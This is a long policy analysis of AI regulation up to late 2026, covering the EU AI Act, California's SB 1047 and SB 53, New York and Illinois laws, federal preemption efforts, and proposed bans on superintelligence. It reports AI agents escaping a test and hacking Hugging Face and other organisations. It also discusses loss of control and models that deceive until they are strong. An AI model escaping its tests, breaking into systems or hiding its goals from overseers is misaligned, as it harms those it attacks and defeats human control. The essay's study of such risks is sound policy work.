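The Act states the duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must show that it complies with the law in some other way.

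The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a framework that sets out how it will test its models and how much risk it will accept. The signatory must consider four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control over the AI, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control was SIAI's main worry in 2003, when most politicians had never heard of it. The largest developers now have to send the Commission written assessments of it. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless they can show that a model is as safe as an earlier one or that they cannot find anybody qualified.

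The EU requires developers to look for dangers and explain how they have reduced them, and it let specialists write the details. Officials can check whether a company has filed a report or hired an evaluator. Yudkowsky had expected legislators to demand "unbreakable" safeguards that merely sounded good. The EU's approach counts against the claim that legislatures cannot write workable rules, though officials may still be unable to tell whether a competent report on loss of control is right.

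The company also decides how much risk it will accept. A developer in a hurry could set that level too high and still comply with its own framework, unless the AI Office objected. In an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and other safety groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify a developer's claims about computing power and test results.

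### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it and fine its developer, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

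Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She wanted to know how leading developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

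By then the AI Office had a more urgent problem. In July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also knows of an incident in May that OpenAI did not report, although the Act requires it to, as Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

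By early December the Commission had announced no penalty against any developer of a general-purpose model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

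Four months is a short time to investigate a company, so the lack of fines proves little by itself. The Commission's record elsewhere is more worrying, because it took two years to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law on online platforms. At that speed, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

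The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks this is far too few. An EU official admitted that Brussels might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. The EU also took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, following US export control orders. These weaknesses are political, and a better-drafted law would still have most of them.

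### Models still in testing

The most serious gap in the drafting is that the Act, as a product law, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Virkkunen told dpa (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026) that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

The Commission denies that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. It told Soares that the duties to reduce risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a narrower reading, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Benifei and three other members of Parliament say that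 the current rules do not cover testing at all. A court may have to decide who is right.

The official's reading would let the EU punish a company after an escape, which might make every laboratory more careful. But a fine would be useless after a hard takeoff, and a superintelligence could be most dangerous before anyone tried to sell it. The Commission's broader reading would deal with this better, because officials could ask for a risk assessment during training. It would be odd for the EU to require developers to study loss of control but let them wait until release, when it might already have happened.

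### The Omnibus and the delay

Most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law that took effect six days before that deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

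According to Legal 500, the official reasons were that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. The legislature had told companies to meet requirements before anyone had finished explaining how, which is this case's best evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction. The new dates also create a loophole. A high-risk system on the market before its deadline is mostly exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes the design, so companies have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant changes.

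But the same amending law shows that the EU can act quickly. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and the ban applied from 2 December 2026, less than five months after the law's adoption. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a system is illegal if such images are its purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, but not merely because someone could misuse it.

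This rule is workable. It does not tell engineers how to build anything, and an inspector can check compliance by typing in a request and seeing what comes out. But that test would not catch the AI Yudkowsky described in his objection to Hibbard's happiness rule, a dangerous one that would behave well for as long as it was weak. The EU's success with deepfakes is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise a superintelligence with bad goals.

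### Does the Act burden the wrong systems?

Some critics complain that the Act burdens ordinary narrow systems while doing little about the most dangerous ones. A small firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants will have to keep records, check its data and arrange human oversight, even though the program is incapable of hacking. Developers of frontier models largely assess themselves, and the Act does not limit how much computing power they can use to train a model.

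Supporters of the Act can reply that a program can do serious harm without being intelligent. Someone rejected for every job by a faulty program has a real grievance that a treaty on superintelligence would not address. Hibbard feared AI that served its owner's interests at everyone else's expense, and the high-risk rules deal with an everyday version of that. Even Yudkowsky was willing to leave such matters to "ordinary politics".

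Developers of general-purpose models also had to comply first. Their legal duties began in August 2025, while the Omnibus has given the firm with the hiring program until December 2027. The duties on developers should help that firm too, because it can ask for documentation about the model inside its product. Brakel and Uuk add that strict rules need not ruin an industry. In aviation, they note, the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. But engineers already knew how to build a safe aircraft, and nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence.

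The complaint about frontier models is harder to answer. The Act makes developers look for catastrophic risks and report them to officials, which is more than any of them had to do in 2003. If a developer finds one, the Commission can order the model off the European market, but the developer could comply while training the model's successor in California.

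## State laws in the United States and the attempt to override them

The EU's AI Act applies to American developers mainly when they sell in Europe. California can regulate them more directly because most of the leading ones are based there. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. Its sponsors (in California, the outside groups that promote a bill) were Economic Security California Action, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This last group is the political arm of a research nonprofit concerned with human extinction, so the bill is a fair test of what happens when a safety group takes a proposal to a legislature.

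### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Its operations threshold is ten times the EU's and a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training. The 1,600 H100 chips that could reach the EU's threshold in ten weeks would need about two years to reach California's.

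Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model or use it internally if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026.

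The bill also required data centres to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off the machines. Hibbard's 2003 draft had relied on hardware controls too.

SB 1047 did not cap the size of a model. A developer could train any model it liked if it took "reasonable care", which a court would judge partly by comparing the developer's protocol with those of its rivals. This avoids the problem Yudkowsky foresaw, of legislators inventing safeguards that only sound good, but the comparison would not reveal carelessness that every company shared. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, described most of its safeguards as requiring companies to have a policy, publish it and follow it.

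Legislators had changed the bill a lot by then. The first version created a Frontier Model Division to enforce the rules, but legislators replaced it with a board inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Some changes weakened the bill, but another made outside audits start sooner. Amendments described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* would have started them in 2028, and the final text moved the start to 2026.

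### Who opposed it, and why the governor said no

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make rules about national security. Meta gives away its models for anyone to download and modify, and the bill would have required developers to take care over modified copies too, unless someone had retrained them on a very large scale. Other critics feared that start-ups would leave the state. Mowshowitz answered in *Guide to SB 1047* that the duties did not apply to anyone spending less than $100 million on a model. That is a good answer for start-ups that train their own small models, but a weaker one for those that build on Meta's models and worry that Meta will stop sharing them.

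The bill's supporters and opponents did not divide neatly by party or industry. Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* notes that Elon Musk wanted it enacted, while Nancy Pelosi and other influential Californians in Congress called it "well intentioned but ill-informed" and asked for a veto. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill.

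Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so the public might feel safe while a smaller, specialised model caused harm. He also complained that it ignored where people used a system, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wrote that any law had to rest on evidence about how AI was developing.

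Newsom's point about small models is correct, but it is an argument for a wider law, and he also thought this one was too strict. Wiener complained that the governor was saying the bill went both too far and not far enough. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he added that he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. Newsom's second objection would suit a program that ranks job applicants, where the danger depends on how it is used, but it applies poorly to a model that might escape from a test before anyone has used it.

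### SB 53: the same subject with fewer duties

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended that the state start with transparency and incident reporting. Wiener wrote the recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

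| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report |
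| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Data centres | Must identify large customers | No requirement |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the model's training cost, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million a violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. A company just large enough to face the full duties would lose at most 0.2% of its annual revenue.

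The remaining provisions mostly require disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The law protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets no standard for the framework, and a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a reason within 30 days. A company that had promised to stop at some danger point could therefore delete the promise if it explained why.

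SB 53 is better than the EU's Act in one respect. It requires large developers in California to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally, whereas the EU's Act may not cover models still in testing. The summaries are confidential, so the public will not learn from them, but at least one official should know about a dangerous model before it goes on sale.

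Much of the bill's narrowing came late. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists more than a dozen concessions legislators had made to opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed both the audits planned for 2030 and the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers. A state department can now only recommend such changes to the legislature.

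Some of the smallest edits may matter most. In the version described in the committee's July analysis, developers had to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The final law requires a report only if the theft causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July version also covered loss of control that caused financial or property damage, while the final law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

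OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no injuries have been reported. Under the July wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report any damage the agents did to Hugging Face's property. Under the enacted wording, the clearest remaining ground for requiring a report is that a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but every part of that is open to legal dispute.

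SB 53 is hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto of SB 1047. It still selects models by size, and it adds a revenue test that excludes even more developers. If SB 1047 would have given the public a false sense of security, SB 53 should do so at least as much. The legislature admitted in the law itself that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need another law. More plausibly, Newsom and the industry objected more to what SB 1047 required than to its size threshold.

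### New York, Illinois and California again

New York's RAISE Act was similarly scaled back when it reached the governor. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much stricter than California's 15 days, and added an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires disclosure and does not restrict development.

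Illinois then went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than the audits California had planned and dropped. It is a disclosure and audit law, so it does not limit what a company may train either. But audits address an obvious weakness of SB 53, under which the state mostly has to take a developer's word that it is following its own framework.

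In September 2026 California added two laws about AI verifiers and auditors, neither of which restricts development. SB 813 concerns independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. As introduced in 2025, it would have given developers who obtained a certificate some protection in court, and some people worried that companies would shop for a lenient certifier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a 2025 version of the second law, under which auditors would have to enrol with the state from January 2027 before carrying out any AI audit that a state law requires. AB 1405 does not require anyone to have an audit, and SB 53 no longer does, so AB 1405's effect on frontier developers depends on other laws.

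### Paperwork or protection?

Critics say laws like these cost developers money without making a catastrophe less likely. A company can write a thorough framework, publish it on time and still train a model that nobody can control. The law requires the company to describe its methods but gives officials little power to object if those methods are bad. MIRI could make the same complaint in arguing for stricter laws, since it thinks no developer's methods are good enough.

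The industry's main complaint is about cost. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a Washington panel on 1 December that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. He also worried about states defining AI products differently (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that a single federal rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue, based on the association's assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

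Few of those bills concern frontier models. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies earning more than $500 million a year, and a firm of that size can afford to write a safety plan. The complaint about small businesses is therefore a poor argument against SB 53, though it may be fair for state laws on hiring software or age checks.

The sponsors reply that a promise is more useful when someone can enforce it. Most large developers had published safety frameworks before 2025, as SB 53 acknowledges, but no law required developers to follow them. Wiener argued after the veto that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". He also rejected the charge that the dangers were imaginary, telling KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that large AI models could make it easier for them.

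Newsom's working group offered a better argument for disclosure. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it, which harmed the public for decades. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else does. A law that makes them publish risk assessments, and punishes misleading statements, gives legislators evidence for a stricter law later. This works if the danger grows slowly enough for people to read the reports. In a hard takeoff, where AI capabilities grow very rapidly, a catastrophe might happen between the first honest report and the second. No one has shown that these laws have prevented an accident.

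### Overriding the states without a statute

While the states were writing these laws, the industry's Republican allies in Washington tried to override them. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The vote should have been much closer if industry money alone decided such votes.

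President Trump then tried to override state laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC said the commission had no such authority either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

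Butler may well be right about the law, but pressure can change legislation without a court ruling. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Before any judge ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had postponed the act once before the lawsuits, so they were probably not the only reason for the change.

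Utah is a clearer example. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed a law much like SB 53 with added protections for children. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House called the proposal "an unfixable bill" in a letter to the Republican leader of the state senate, and the bill died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia has since won a seat in the senate and plans to bring the bill back.

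### What Congress has done since the election

The serious attempt at a federal statute comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year override, which they predicted companies would use in court to get state protections struck down.

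In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A safety group that asks Congress for a national law therefore takes a risk it does not take in Sacramento, because a weak national law could replace stronger state laws and leave the public worse off than if Congress had passed nothing.

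Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one and override only weaker laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. More than two dozen House members have formed a bipartisan caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills.

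Congress has not passed any of this, and the new members do not take their seats until January. With 56 senators, the Democrats are four short of the 60 they would normally need to end debate on a bill. They are much further from the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. A federal floor would also disappoint the industry, since companies would still face different rules in different states. And somebody would have to decide which law is more protective if, for example, one state required faster incident reports and another required better audits.

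### Does dilution prove that engagement is futile?

If a group's goal was to stop dangerous models, there is a strong case that working through state governments was futile. Between them, California and New York removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the shutdown requirement, and greatly reduced the financial penalties. The remaining duties resemble what the larger developers already did voluntarily. A prediction in 2023 that legislators would turn the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's proposal into a reporting requirement would have been about right.

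Some of the provisions cut from earlier bills are coming back, so their removal doesn't prove that working through governments is futile. Illinois restored audits within a year of California dropping them. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have given no official such direct power to stop development, because California's attorney general would have had to ask a court. Other members of Congress have proposed compulsory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. These federal proposals are only bills, but safety groups now have state laws to build on, which they didn't have in 2023.

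Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claimed on the day of the veto that SB 1047 had "inspired a national movement". He had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim holds up for California, where the veto led to the working group, whose report led to SB 53. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's threshold, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster. The link to other states is looser, though the copying is visible. Fiefia's bill in Utah used SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, $500 million revenue test and 15-day deadline, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

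However, the version that spread was the one the industry could accept. The vetoed bill did prepare the laws that followed, but the veto also helped determine how weak they would be. By the summer of 2026, legislators could also point to real break-ins by AI agents instead of hypothetical ones. Illinois might have passed an audit law then even if Wiener had never written a bill, but it would have had to write one without another state's law to improve on.

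## Campaigns in London and Washington to ban superintelligence

The groups behind SB 1047 asked California only to make developers careful. Other campaigners have directly asked elected representatives to ban superintelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction by superintelligent AI, built support in the British Parliament and is now expanding in Washington.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

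ControlAI's staff meet legislators and tell them, "without mincing words", what superintelligence could do to humanity. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act had left out extinction, so ControlAI's campaign is a fair test of the blunter message. According to ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, built a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and prompted two debates in the House of Lords. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, counts its results from December 2024 and also credits it with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where he testified along with Bourgon, Tegmark and Aguirre.

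Dividing 110 by 200 gives a rough estimate that a little over half of the people ControlAI met publicly supported it. The British share would be higher if some of the 200 were not British, and lower if some supporters joined without a briefing. Legislators who accept a meeting about human extinction are also probably more worried than those who ignore the invitation. The two Houses have roughly 1,500 members, so the coalition includes fewer than one in ten of them, even if all its members sit at Westminster.

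It is still a good result for a small group. Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and stick to respectable policies, but scores of British politicians put their names to a warning about superintelligence.

*Cheat sheet*, a guide for volunteers meeting American legislators, draws on more than 140 of ControlAI's briefings. It recommends trying out new arguments on staffers because they are candid about what works. It also tells volunteers to accept a coffee if offered one, and not to change their approach too much after a few meetings. The statistics it supplies include a 2025 poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI needs rules. That figure is of limited use because it doesn't show which rules they want.

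### No bill from the British government

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was mainly worried about human rights, so ministers could follow its advice and still pass a bill that doesn't cover superintelligence.

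ControlAI's supporters can't do much to change the law by themselves. A British government with a large majority controls most of the time in the House of Commons, and a bill that ministers oppose almost never becomes law. Peers can debate superintelligence and make a minister reply, but this doesn't change the law. Supporting the coalition also doesn't commit a lawmaker to voting for a ban. Someone who sees superintelligence as a threat to national security can still prefer testing or diplomacy, or even want Britain to build it first.

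Ministers have usually said that existing regulators should deal with most AI where people use it. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047. Both arguments apply poorly to models that escape during testing. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers cooperate voluntarily and the institute cannot stop a release.

The EU took almost three years to get from a proposal to a vote on the final law, so the lack of a British bill doesn't yet show that the briefings failed. ControlAI has so far raised awareness but not changed policy, and it says it wants to move faster "from awareness to policy action".

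### From a statement to a bill

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls, in a single sentence, for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied. It sets a high bar for superintelligence, defining it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

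The statement's signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and former Donald Trump adviser Steve Bannon. *Cheat sheet* puts the total at more than 136,000. The organisers could assemble such a mixed group partly because the statement leaves out what its signatories would argue about, such as who would enforce the prohibition, what it would cost, and who would decide that scientists agree.

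A petition has no legal force, but respected signatories can help a legislator make the case for a bill. In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres, which quoted the Statement's sentence and named Hinton and Bengio. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had until then mostly attacked the industry's owners. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face.

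ControlAI was asking for a ban in Washington too. It says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages urging their elected officials to prohibit superintelligence. Each American has two senators and one representative, so the messages could have come from about 65,000 people if each wrote to all three.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, while the Statement's prohibition would end once its two conditions were met. Someone could therefore sign the Statement and oppose the bill.

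Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, have defined superintelligence in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, includes any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A critic could argue that chatbots already on sale do so. The press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" and any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Neither definition makes clear whether the AI is being compared with an average person or the best expert in each field. The Statement avoids that problem by requiring an AI to outperform everybody.

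The pause would apply to advanced AI, which the House bill generally defines as any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the EU's. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Large government departments nearly always have vacancies, so the staffing requirement could prolong the pause for years. It would also create odd incentives, because a president who opposed the pause would have to fill the department quickly to end it, while senators who supported the pause could delay confirming the department's officials.

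After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before building a model and get its approval before releasing one. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, change it or disable it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though a superintelligence might be able to resist.

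Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit assets. Under SB 53, a company can be fined at most $1 million per violation.

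Finally, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would share this work with the State Department. The United States would begin the pause without waiting for any other country, while MIRI's draft treaty needs both the United States and China from the beginning.

### The list of precursor traits

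Besides counting operations, the bill would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition: any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and one concerns getting around restrictions to break into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for use inside a company. The ban would therefore apply to models still in testing, which the EU's Act may not cover.

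Two hypothetical systems show where the bill would and would not apply. The first is a virus-design program trained on biological data with 10^23 operations. It can make a disease more contagious, but it cannot write a letter. The second is an office assistant trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. It writes letters, plans trips and answers legal questions about as well as a competent clerk, but it does not excel at any task.

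| Part of the bill | Virus designer (narrow but dangerous) | Office assistant (general but modest) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
| Ban on precursor traits | Applies, because it helps to design biological weapons | May apply, because it can write a convincing lie |
| Pause on advanced AI | Does not apply | Applies |

The virus-designing program fails the "most domains" test. It might help somebody kill many people, but that person would do the planning and release the virus, so a court would probably not find that the program itself could destroy humanity. The list of traits does cover the program, but a defence lawyer could point out that a program that only designs viruses could never lead to superintelligence, and ask whether having a listed trait still counts. A narrow program that was dangerous in a way the list does not mention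 would be legal.

The assistant would have escaped the pause if its makers had stopped training at 9 × 10^24 operations. Above the threshold, they could not fine-tune it even for a minor change, such as making it more polite. The deception trait could be a bigger problem for them, because any model that can write a detective story can probably write a lie. If the courts counted that ability as deception, they would ban a mediocre assistant outright. If they counted only models that deceive people on their own initiative, the assistant would escape the ban, but inspectors would have to work out what a model was trying to do.

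The list would work worst against the AI that Yudkowsky described to Hibbard, which behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. Officials can find a trait only if the model shows it during their tests.

### Would the bill ban AI that people already use?

Reason argues that it would, based on the sponsors' words. In their press release, the sponsors warned that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. For the second, Reason cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. It is debatable whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason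 points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification.

Tom's Guide says that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but Reason seems closer to the truth about the most advanced models. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, so some of this is deliberate. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let a company keep a model after fixing it. But nobody knows how to reliably remove a language model's ability to deceive without damaging its other abilities.

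The word "possess" could extend the offence to people outside the companies. Many capable models are free to download, and Tom's Guide notes that the criminal penalties cover some individuals with no connection to a company. A student with a banned model on a home computer might therefore be charged, although prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. The sponsors could avoid this by limiting the offence to developers and large operators.

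### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already introduced a milder bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy that developers would have to take part in before releasing an advanced system. Officials would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

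| | Sanders–Casar | Hawley–Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|
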